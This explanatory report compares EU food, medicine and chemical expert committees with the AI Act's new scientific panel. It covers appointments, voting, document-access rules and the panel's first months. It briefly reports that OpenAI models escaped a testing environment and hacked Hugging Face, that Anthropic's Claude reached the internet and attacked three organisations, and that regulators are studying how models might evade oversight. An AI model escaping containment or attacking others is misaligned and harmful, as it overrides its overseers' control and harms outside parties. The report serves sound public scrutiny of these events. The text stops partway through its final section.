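# EU scientific committees on food, medicines and chemicals as precedents for expert oversight of AI

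## What are the EU's scientific committees on food, medicines and chemicals?

The scientific committees of the European Union's food, medicines and chemicals agencies are standing groups of outside experts who assess how much harm a product or substance could do. They advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, which makes the legal decision. The Commission has consulted standing committees of scientists on food since 1974. In June 2026 the EU appointed a broadly similar body for artificial intelligence, a scientific panel of 60 experts, and the older committees' experience may show what to expect of it.

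The committees belong to three EU agencies, which are public bodies that EU law creates for specialised tasks, with their own staff and budgets, outside the Commission's departments. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in Parma, covers food, animal feed, pesticides, plant health and animal welfare. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is in Amsterdam. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), in Helsinki, works mainly under REACH, the EU's chemicals law. At each agency, a secretariat of permanent staff prepares the committees' work, proposes which expert should handle which file and checks the interests that experts declare. The experts, most of whom work for other employers, adopt the scientific opinion, not the staff. An opinion is a committee's formal written answer to a question it has received or raised itself.

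EFSA divides its work among eleven panels on subjects such as food additives and genetically modified organisms. A Scientific Committee, made up of the panel chairs and a few other members, sits above them. EMA has several committees. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) matters most here because it evaluates new drugs. ECHA has a Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and a Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC), and many files need an opinion from both.

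Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of what harm something could do, how likely that harm is and how severe. Risk management is the decision about how to respond, which weighs the science against costs, benefits and public values. In its glossary, EFSA (2024) divides risk assessment into four steps. For a new food colouring, toxicologists first establish what kind of damage it can cause (hazard identification) and at what dose (hazard characterisation). They then estimate how much of it people eat (exposure assessment) and compare that amount with the harmful dose (risk characterisation). A colouring that damages rats' livers at very high doses may pose little risk to people who eat a tiny fraction of that amount. Deciding whether to permit the colouring, and with what limit or label, is risk management. EU law has kept such decisions separate from the scientific assessment since the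 food scandals of the 1990s.

The committees differ in how far they go beyond assessing risk into managing it. EFSA's panels estimate the risk and leave its management to others. The CHMP weighs a drug's benefits against its risks and recommends that the Commission authorise or refuse it, so its opinion is close to a draft of the decision. SEAC goes further into risk management, since its members estimate what society would gain or lose if the EU restricted a chemical.

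| Committee | Who nominates | Who appoints | Term | Question it answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA panels and Scientific Committee | Scientists apply to an open call; EFSA's executive director proposes a list | EFSA's Management Board | 5 years | What risk does this food, additive, pesticide or organism pose? | The Commission, usually after a vote of member states |
| EMA: CHMP | Each member state | The same state, after consulting EMA's Management Board | 3 years, renewable | Do the drug's quality, safety and efficacy justify authorisation? | The Commission, after a vote of member states |
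| ECHA: RAC | Member states | ECHA's Management Board, one or two from each state's nominees | 3 years, renewable | What risk does this chemical pose in use, and would the proposed controls reduce it? | The Commission, after a vote of member states |
| ECHA: SEAC | Member states | ECHA's Management Board, one or two from each state's nominees | 3 years, renewable | What would society gain and lose from restricting or allowing the use? | The Commission, after a vote of member states |

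### How experts get their seats

EFSA selects its experts much as a research funder selects reviewers. It published an open call in February 2023 for the 2024–2029 term and received 1,529 applications from 70 countries (EFSA 2024). Evaluators ruled out 265 applicants, mainly for lacking recent scientific output or enough professional experience, and scored the other 1,264 out of 100. Applicants could earn up to 40 points for experience in food-safety assessment, 40 for publications in peer-reviewed English-language journals, and 20 for experience in reviewing scientific work. The pass mark was 50, and 797 applicants reached it.

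The executive director chose 183 of those 797 candidates, matching them to the expertise each panel needed. The agency screened the declarations of interests only after this selection. These are public statements in which experts list jobs, funding, shares and other ties that could affect their judgement. The agency accepted 93% of the declarations it examined. The other 614 candidates went onto a reserve list, from which EFSA can fill vacancies and staff its working groups until mid-2029.

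In July 2024, 180 experts began five-year terms, roughly one for every eight applicants. The law allows each panel between 11 and 21 members, depending on workload. The director proposed 12 members for the panel on food contact materials, the smallest, and the full 21 for the plant health panel. According to EFSA, 40% of the appointees work for universities, 38% for government or public research institutes, and 12% for national risk-assessment bodies. The remaining 10% are retired or self-employed. A 2019 law on the transparency of food-risk assessment introduced the five-year term.

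No member state has a right to a seat at EFSA. The agency considers geography only when candidates have equal expertise, and the result is lopsided, with Italians, Germans, Spaniards, French and Dutch making up 62% of the people the director proposed. The agency also favours sitting members, who were 9% of applicants but 51% of the final proposal. Some of this is to be expected from a scoring system that gives 40 points for experience in assessment. It keeps skill in the panels, but it also makes a newcomer's chances much worse than one in eight.

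In the CHMP, by contrast, every member state appoints one member and one alternate, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so Malta has the same representation as Germany. EMA requests these nominations through diplomatic channels. Its *Nomination of representatives in the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2025), for example, is a letter from the agency's executive director to Estonia's ambassador to the EU. The members elect their own chair and may co-opt up to five specialists to fill gaps left by the national appointments. The current five cover subjects such as biostatistics and gene and cell therapy.

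In EMA's *CHMP members*, only three of the 27 members appointed by EU states, those from Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia, give a university or university hospital as their affiliation or address. The others work for a national medicines authority or a health ministry, and all five co-opted specialists come from national authorities. Both the CHMP and EFSA's panels adopt scientific opinions, but the CHMP consists largely of professional regulators, while an EFSA panel looks more like an academic working group.

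ECHA's system lies between those of the other two agencies. Governments nominate candidates, and the agency's Management Board must appoint one or two from each nominating state. Members of RAC and SEAC then serve in a personal capacity. Article 85 of REACH, reproduced in ReachOnline's *Establishment of the Committees*, forbids governments to give them instructions that conflict with their tasks or with the agency's independence. The same article requires members to coordinate with their national authority and states to give them scientific and technical support, so members still depend on their home governments for time and resources.

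Under the same article, an ECHA employee chairs each of the two committees, and Commission representatives may attend every meeting as observers. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, the majority's position becomes the opinion, and ECHA must also publish the minority's position and reasons.

ECHA has had more trouble than EFSA finding enough people. RAC has room for 60 regular members, two for each of the 27 EU states and the three associated ones. According to ECHA's *Background Paper* (2024), which the agency wrote to help governments choose nominees, 14 of those places were vacant in October 2024. The agency was looking for epidemiologists, toxicologists and specialists in occupational medicine, as well as people who knew about batteries and drinking water, which recent laws had added to RAC's duties. Only governments can nominate members, so ECHA cannot fill vacancies by advertising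 for candidates, as EFSA can.

### From dossier to decision

Most reviews begin with a dossier, the studies a company submits to show that its product meets the legal standard. The committees compare the dossier with the published literature and ask for more information where they find gaps. They do not normally run their own experiments.

A company with a new cancer drug, for example, applies to EMA for a marketing authorisation. The CHMP names a rapporteur, the member who leads the assessment and writes its first draft, and a co-rapporteur. The evaluation may last up to 210 "active" days, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. The clock stops once or twice while the company answers the committee's questions, usually for three months the first time and one month the second, so the whole assessment tends to take about a year. The committee then votes on an opinion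 for or against authorisation. EMA sends the opinion to the Commission, which drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member-state representatives. If the Commission adopts a decision to authorise the drug, the company may sell it throughout the EU.

Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 to a reform of EU medicines law that will change these rules. The new regulation enters into force on 23 December, and most of the reform will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The reform cuts the assessment from 210 days to 180 and reduces EMA's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and a committee on drug safety. It also gives patients and health professionals more seats. EMA expects the simpler structure to free scientists to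 advise companies earlier, but EPTRI worries that merging the committees may leave the agency without permanent, dedicated expertise on medicines for children.

Chemicals follow a different route. REACH lists some substances, including certain carcinogens, that a firm must apply for an authorisation to keep using. RAC examines the risk to workers and the environment from that particular use, including the working conditions and protective measures described in the application. SEAC examines the economic side: what the firm and its customers would lose without the substance, the health costs of continued use, and whether an alternative exists. Members do most of this work in writing, with rapporteurs drafting the opinions between meetings and the other members sending comments. A RAC working group also reviews each file before the full committee, which meets four times a year, considers it.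 The two opinions then go to the Commission, which again drafts a decision for the member states to vote on.

ECHA also handles files that no company has started. If a member state or the agency itself thinks a chemical needs an EU-wide restriction, it must write the proposal and assemble the evidence. RAC then judges whether the restriction would reduce the risk. The burden of proof is therefore on the public authorities proposing the restriction, whereas in an authorisation it is on the applicant that wants to continue using the chemical.

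Genetically modified crops are a good example of how EFSA works because their approval takes many steps. A company that wants to import a modified maize for food or feed submits a dossier to a national authority, which passes it to EFSA. Staff check that the file is complete. The panel on genetically modified organisms (the director proposed 17 members for it in the latest round) then assesses whether the plant is as safe as its conventional counterpart and adopts an opinion. The Commission drafts an authorisation and sends it to the member states.

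In 2017 the European Commission reported that member states had never reached the required majority for or against a draft authorisation of a genetically modified organism, or of food or feed made from one. Under the voting rules, the Commission must still decide.

### The vote of the member states

Comitology is the procedure in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft implementing decisions, which carry out existing laws. These committees are easily confused with the scientific ones, but their members speak for governments. Each state sends one representative, and a Commission official chairs the committee. The Comitology Regulation (European Union, 2011) provides for only two procedures. Under the advisory procedure, the Commission must take "the utmost account" of the committee's view but may depart from it. Decisions of the kind described above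 go through the stricter examination procedure.

The result there depends on a qualified majority, which the European Commission's *Comitology* page defines as 55% of member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt a draft that a qualified majority supports, and may not adopt one that a qualified majority opposes. In contested fields, often neither side reaches a qualified majority. Officials call this outcome "no opinion", although most governments may have had definite opinions.

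Abstentions explain much of this. The thresholds are shares of all member states and of the whole EU population, including states that don't vote, so an abstention makes a majority harder to reach for both sides. If Germany, France, Italy and Spain all abstain, neither side can reach 65% of the population, even if the other 23 states vote together. A government facing angry voters and a favourable scientific opinion from EFSA can abstain and let Brussels take the blame for either result.

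After a "no opinion", the Commission may generally adopt its draft or submit an amended one. According to a European Commission staff paper, it may not simply adopt the draft if the draft concerns certain sensitive areas, if the underlying law rules out adoption, or if a simple majority of the committee's members opposes it. The sensitive areas include the health and safety of humans, animals and plants, which covers much of the work of EFSA, EMA and ECHA.

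In those cases the draft goes to an appeal committee. *Proposal to amend EU comitology rules* (2017), a briefing from the law firm Covington, describes its members as the states' permanent representatives, who are their ambassadors to the EU. The voting rules are the same as before. More senior people were supposed to find a compromise that their juniors had missed, but on genetically modified organisms the second vote had the same result as the first every time. If the appeal committee also fails to reach a qualified majority, the decision returns to the Commission.

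When member states deadlock over an authorisation, the European Commission must still decide, because the law entitles the company that applied to an answer. The European Parliament notes that the Commission has been legally obliged to take authorisation decisions without a majority of member states for or against, and gives genetically modified organisms and the weedkiller glyphosate as examples. In such cases the Commission has no instruction from the committee of member states to follow and no vote to justify its choice, so the agency's scientific opinion is the strongest basis it has for a decision.

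Such deadlock is rare across the EU's business as a whole. According to Covington, under 2% of the Commission's proposals end in "no opinion", which leaves the Commission to decide alone. But these cases are concentrated in health and consumer policy. According to Parltrack, a website that follows files through the European Parliament, the appeal committee discussed 12 drafts in 2018, all from that field. It delivered no opinion on any of them, and the Commission then adopted 11. The low overall rate is therefore a poor guide to disputed products, where deadlock has at times been the normal result.

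Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, can object that a draft exceeds the powers the underlying law gave the Commission. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may keep the text unchanged. Parliament passed nine resolutions making this objection in 2018, and the Council passed none.

The Commission has disliked this arrangement for some time. In February 2017 it proposed changing the appeal committee's rules, including by no longer counting abstentions, and argued that governments should share responsibility for sensitive decisions. Parliament and the Council could not agree on the proposal, and their positions "remained far apart" five years later, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)664* (2023).

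## What has the EU set up for AI?

The EU's expert body for artificial intelligence was also created through comitology. The EU's 2024 AI Act required the Commission to set up a scientific panel through an implementing act, and member states voted on the draft under the examination procedure. The resulting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) covers who may sit on the panel, who runs it and how its members can get information from the companies that build AI models.

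The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The panel focuses mainly on systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable of these models.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, which reproduces the Act's text, the panel's tasks include warning the AI Office of possible systemic risks and helping to develop benchmarks and other ways of testing what models can do. The panel also advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. A company with a model in this class must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).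 The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models on grounds such as their number of users.

National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each member state, may also ask the panel for help. None of the panel's listed tasks resembles the CHMP's opinion on a new drug, because developers do not submit a dossier to the panel and wait for its view before releasing a model.

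### The national quotas

The panel may have up to 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and chose 60 for the first term. Members serve for two years, less than on any of the older committees, and the Commission may reappoint them. A short term suits a field where expertise can become outdated quickly, but members who want to stay need the Commission's approval more often.

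The panel must have one to three members from each EU state and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These three European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries are also in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them. Switzerland is in EFTA but not in the EEA, so the quota does not cover it. At least four-fifths of the panel must be EU or EEA nationals.

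On a panel of 60, half the seats go to one member from each of the 30 EU and EEA countries. The four-fifths rule reserves 48 seats for EU and EEA nationals, so they must also fill another 18. The Commission may choose which countries these 18 come from, as long as no country has more than three members. The last 12 seats are open to any nationality. Members are counted by nationality, not workplace, so a Swede employed in California counts towards Sweden's total.

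Kai Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected to these quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act negotiations, wrote that governments had used their vote on the implementing act to press for national seats. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert fully prepared for the work. He thought earlier European expert groups had contained too many generalists who knew the policy debate well but understood the technology poorly. He wanted people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies that made them, and younger researchers who would devote enough time to the work.

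Zenner urged the Commission to use an exception in the regulation. The Commission may leave a country without a member if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if keeping to the quota would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The exception does not extend to the four-fifths share, so it could not have brought in more people from outside Europe. (Zenner counted Switzerland among the countries that share the 48 reserved seats, which is a mistake.)

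The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commented on the draft regulation and asked for it to allow more non-European experts, because expertise in AI risk is scarce everywhere. It argued that Europeans would still hold the majority needed to issue a warning or recommend a chair.

The appointments addressed some of these criticisms. The European Commission's page for the panel lists 49 EU and EEA nationals and 11 others: two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Commission therefore filled all but one of the seats it could give to people from outside the EU and EEA. It made almost no use of the exception, since all 27 member states and every other EEA country except Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, have at least one member.

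Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three members on the AI panel, so the cap may have kept out good candidates from those countries. It has also spread the seats more widely than at EFSA. The five nationalities that made up 62% of EFSA's proposed members hold 14 of the panel's 60 seats, or 23%.

Zenner's worry about the minimum applies at most to the 16 countries with a single member, since countries with more members would have met it anyway. Nationality alone can't show whether those 16 people are weaker than the candidates they displaced. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, now chairs the panel. According to the Commission, most members work at universities, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

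### How much runs through the Commission

Unlike the older committees, the AI panel is not part of an agency. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide its secretariat, so the AI Office helps organise the panel's work and also receives its advice.

The European Commission selects the panel's members itself after an open call. Under the Commission's regulation, the panel votes to recommend a chair and a vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them. After consulting the chair, the Commission may also name a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, whereas the CHMP chooses its own rapporteurs. The panel's members can adopt rules of procedure only on a proposal from the secretariat, which consists of Commission staff, and with the secretariat's agreement.

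National authorities can't approach the panel directly either. They apply to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether their request is necessary and proportionate and must give reasons if it refuses.

Members have some protection against this influence. The AI Act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone. They may start work on a warning or another task on their own initiative, although the Commission pays only for tasks the AI Office requested. If three members want a hearing with companies, campaigners or other outsiders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, and the Commission must publish the conclusions.

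The Commission must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it may withhold those that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". That last ground could cover a lot, since governments increasingly treat AI as strategic.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired several outside specialists, including METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to help its regulators recognise signs that a model might evade human oversight. The AI Office could therefore get technical advice on a model without asking the panel.

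### Asking a company for documents

A drug company that wants an authorisation has a strong reason to answer the CHMP's questions. The AI panel has no similar leverage over developers, and if it wants their documents, it has to ask the Commission to demand them.

Panel members advising on how to test whether models can break into corporate networks might need a developer's unpublished results. They can request these only if the Commission or its staff has already appointed a rapporteur for the task. At least one-third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, must authorise the rapporteur to make the request. The rapporteur must then show that the work cannot go ahead without the documents and that the request covers no more than the work requires.

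Once the request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the company's trade secrets. Until it decides, the AI Office may ask the rapporteur for more information, and the request does not count as complete until that information arrives. An official who keeps asking for information could therefore make the process take much longer than two weeks.

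If the AI Office refuses, it must tell the panel why. The regulation provides no appeal, but the AI Office has to report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so member states could see a pattern of refusals.

If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company. The company must reply. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state the deadline and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

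At least 20 members of the panel must back a request for documents, but only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in total, may read the reply, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office may still deny access if it foresees a security risk. These restrictions protect commercial secrets and test results that could be dangerous if leaked, but they also make it hard for the other members to check their colleagues' conclusions.

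The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning about a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 on a full panel, and must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, for instance by demanding information, evaluating the model or asking the company to take measures. If it decides against acting, it closes the alert. The AI Office must give reasons when it turns down a request for documents, but the regulation does not expressly require it to give reasons for closing an alert, so the panel may never learn why it did not act.

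If the AI Office investigates, panel members may examine the product more directly than the older committees, which seldom run their own tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if needed, and allows the Commission to appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. Members who do this work must give up any current panel task on which the Commission thinks they could no longer be impartial.

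### The panel's first six months

The Commission took almost a year to recruit the panel. It accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, only two months after the panel was formed.

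OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

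On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. They discussed the incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. Virkkunen told the members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

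After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. Uuk (2026) cites a report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This topic was on the agenda on 9 October, so the question may have come from the panel, but the Commission has not said which questions its experts proposed.

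This is the panel's clearest influence so far, and it seems to have happened informally. The Commission can demand information from a company on its own authority, and the AI Office was already pursuing both companies when the panel offered its questions. Nothing the Commission has published suggests that a rapporteur had to gather 20 signatures. Informal cooperation is quicker than the formal procedure, but it depends on the AI Office wanting the panel's help, so this case is little evidence of what would happen if the two disagreed.

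Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

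It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute is about how to read the law, so the panel's AI expertise can settle only part of it.

The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online, and members met in person for the first time. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and where it wanted scientific help, and invited them to suggest topics. They then discussed the scope of their initial work on model evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the panel's work to the member states' representatives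 five days earlier, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

Few results have been published so far. The European Commission's page for the panel, last updated on 5 November, carries no opinions, rules of procedure or qualified alerts, and the notice of 25 November mentions none. The Advisory Forum, a separate body of companies, academics and civil-society groups that the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November. The panel's rules are especially important because they may add steps to the procedure for issuing an alert and must specify how members vote, including whether silence counts as consent. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the rules and, with exceptions for secrecy, the panel's opinions. It does not expressly require alerts to be published, so the panel could issue one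 without the public knowing.

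## Why is assessing a risk kept apart from deciding what to do about it?

The EU separates risk assessment from risk management for two reasons. Politicians learned from mad cow disease that officials with an industry to protect may pressure their scientific advisers, and EU law limits how much decision-making power the institutions can delegate to an agency. The distinction comes from the United States, where the scientists who gave it its standard form advised against giving the two tasks to separate organisations.

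### The American Red Book

During the 1970s, US regulators fought bitter disputes over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Critics often attacked the science behind the regulators' decisions, and some proposed having risk assessment done elsewhere. Congress ordered a study of that idea from the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book, in 1983. Its committee included academics, a trade-union safety official and an employee of a chemical company.

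The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management much as the EU does now, and divided assessment into the four steps that EFSA still uses under slightly different names.

It held that assessment involves judgement as well as science. Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that people take in 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. The chemical will give one person in 10,000 a tumour if the risk falls in proportion to the dose, but nobody if there is a safe threshold between the two doses. An experiment can hardly settle which is right, because even if the risk is proportional, 10,000 rats on the low dose would be expected to develop only one extra tumour. Someone has to choose which assumption to use, and a cautious person may choose differently from a relaxed one.

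The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the wider social and economic choices of risk management. It wanted US agencies to write this policy down in common guidelines, so that assessors would not reargue the same general questions for every chemical. The guidelines would leave room for unusual evidence.

The committee compared the organisational arrangements at four federal regulators and found no clear advantage in any of them, though it admitted that the agencies were too different for a firm comparison. It thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which moving the scientists elsewhere would not fix. It also thought that a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and that scientists and regulators had to talk to each other. It therefore recommended keeping the scientists inside the regulators. It also recommended that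 agencies have outside scientists review major assessments and explain in writing why they had chosen one assumption over another.

### Mad cow disease

European politicians went further because of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in contaminated feed. Officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. In *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, the science policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone trace much of what followed to the fact that Britain's agriculture ministry had to both promote the interests of farmers and food companies and protect the public from unsafe food.

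Slaughtering almost the entire British herd to control BSE might have cost £12–15 billion. Compensating farmers for removing only the visibly sick animals, most of which were still going into human food, would have cost about £1.5 million up to mid-1988. Nobody knew whether people could catch the disease, but even much better evidence would not have shown how much to spend to avoid a small chance of a terrible outcome. In February 1988 officials recommended removing the sick animals and compensating farmers. The minister, John MacGregor, refused, asking where the offsetting savings would come from and fearing for beef exports.

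That was a political decision, made by a minister. The problem with the scientific advice was harder to see. On the day it first met, in June 1988, an expert committee under Sir Richard Southwood insisted that visibly sick cattle be removed from the food chain. It did not recommend keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of food, although infected animals show no symptoms for years. Southwood said in 1996 that the members had considered this "a no-goer" because the ministry already found their proposals "pretty revolutionary". The ministry did ban brains and some other offal in November 1989. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that, between the committee's first recommendation and the end of 1989, people ate about 30,000 infected cattle that were more than halfway through the incubation period.

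Ministers then used science to defend their policy. In May 1990 the government's advisers said they could not justify telling people there was no risk to humans. In June the agriculture minister assured members of the British parliament that science had clearly shown the country's beef to be "perfectly safe". The experts had trimmed their advice to what they thought politicians would accept, and politicians had then claimed more scientific support than the experts gave them. Separating risk assessment from policy decisions could help with both problems, but Southwood's explanation suggests that it would not entirely stop experts from trimming their advice. His committee consisted of outside experts, and it seems to have held back without being told to by the ministry.

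On 20 March 1996 the British government announced a link between BSE and a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is fatal in people. Attention turned to Brussels, where the agriculture commissioner had been responsible for all three of scientific advice, legislation and enforcement (European Voice, 1997). The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, which *Euro MPs pull no punches in BSE inquiry* (Mann, 1997) describes as the first such committee to finish its work.

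The inquiry examined the Scientific Veterinary Committee, which advised the Commission, and the separate veterinary committee in which governments voted. Its February 1997 report, quoted in *The Creation of the European Food Authority* (Lafond, 2001), found that opaque procedures had allowed "national and/or industrial interests to infiltrate" EU decisions. It also criticised pressure on civil servants and poor coordination between Commission departments. Others complained that the committees contained too many British scientists with an interest in playing down the danger. An official quoted in a press report archived by European Sources Online said that the Scientific Veterinary Committee's membership had changed after someone submitted a controversial note.

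These accusations were stronger than the inquiry's final verdict. The inquiry found failures by both the Commission and the British government but did not accuse either of a deliberate cover-up, according to The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis*. Parliament still gave the Commission until the end of 1997 to reform or face a vote of censure, which could have removed every commissioner, according to The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*.

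The Commission quickly transferred the scientific committees and food inspections to its consumer-policy department under Emma Bonino, while responsibility for legislation stayed elsewhere. An international call for members drew more than 1,500 applicants. Eight new committees, coordinated by a Scientific Steering Committee, replaced six old ones. The Commission promised to publish the new committees' opinions, including the views of dissenting members.

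This first European split was between departments of the same Commission, whose staff still provided the committees' secretariats. It also left the scientists with more work than they could handle. The European Commission's *The Scientific Steering Committee (SSC)* reports that the steering committee spent almost three-quarters of its time and resources on BSE and related diseases. When dioxin, a toxic pollutant, got into the food supply in 1999, the committees could respond only by delaying other assessments. A larger permanent organisation would therefore have been useful even if nobody had doubted the scientists' independence.

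### Why EFSA cannot decide

The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (January 2000) proposed a new authority that would assess risks and tell the public about them, but not manage them. The Commission gave three reasons for this limit. Regulation required political judgement about what society wanted, so handing it to an independent body could weaken democratic accountability. The Commission also needed to keep regulation and inspection together so that it could act on what its inspectors found. Finally, the EU treaties did not allow an agency to have regulatory power.

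All three arguments explain why politicians should keep the decisions, whereas the BSE scandal had mainly shown why they should stay out of the science. Both lines of argument supported separating the two tasks, which may be why the separation won such wide support. Lafond lists eight governments that clearly favoured a sharp separation at a ministerial meeting in March 2000, including those of Germany and France. Only Luxembourg doubted that it was always practicable, and it wanted the authority to have a say in individual decisions on whether products could go on sale.

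The treaty argument goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let outside bodies run a scheme for scrap metal. The Court held that an institution may delegate precisely defined executive powers, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. Under that rule, an institution may delegate checking whether an application is complete, but clearly not deciding how much cancer risk to accept in exchange for cheaper food.

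Lawyers have argued for decades about which powers *Meroni* allows agencies to hold. Lafond found disagreement even inside the Commission, whose legal service opposed giving agencies regulatory powers. The Court has since loosened the rule, accepting that an agency may take binding decisions where legislation sets precise conditions and courts can review the result. *Meroni* is therefore a weaker obstacle than it looked in 2000. The Commission did not rule out giving the food authority more power later, perhaps after a treaty change.

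The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) founded EFSA in January of that year. Under Article 6, risk assessors must rely on the available scientific evidence and work in an "independent, objective and transparent manner". Risk managers must "take into account the results of risk assessment", and EFSA's opinions in particular. They must also consider "other factors legitimate to the matter" and, where it applies, the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures while the science is still uncertain. The European Commission's White Paper had earlier given examples of other legitimate factors, including animal welfare, the environment and consumers' expectations.

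The wording is stricter for scientists than for politicians. An assessor who lets the price of beef affect a risk estimate has broken the rule, but the Commission may weigh the estimate against other factors and decide differently. Its duty to "take into account" the science means that it must consider it, and the courts have had to work out how good the Commission's reasons must be when it departs from a scientific opinion.

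### How far each agency goes

EFSA separates assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it more strictly than the other two agencies do. The European Parliament and Council limited its role in policy to scientific advice and technical support. A panel can conclude that a pesticide endangers birds, but it does not consider whether farmers could manage without the pesticide.

The CHMP, EMA's committee for human medicines, can't separate assessing a risk from judging whether it is acceptable. Suppose a cancer drug gives patients four more months of life on average and causes heart failure in 2% of them. A committee that only listed the harms would never recommend it, so the members have to judge whether the extra months are worth the danger. This judgement attracts less suspicion in medicine because the same patient usually stands to gain and to lose, and doctors make similar judgements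 every day. With a pesticide, the farmer gets most of the benefit while other people or bees bear much of the risk. The National Research Council saw this uneven distribution as one cause of the American disputes.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has one committee to estimate risks, the Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), and another to weigh costs, the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC). This lets the Commission distinguish the scientific estimate from the economic judgement. Because SEAC only advises, ECHA can take economics into account while politicians still make the final decision.

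The EU has never applied a single rule about how far scientists should go beyond assessing a risk. Luxembourg's unsuccessful proposal in 2000 would have made EFSA, the food safety authority, somewhat more like the CHMP, the human medicines committee.

### Value choices inside the science

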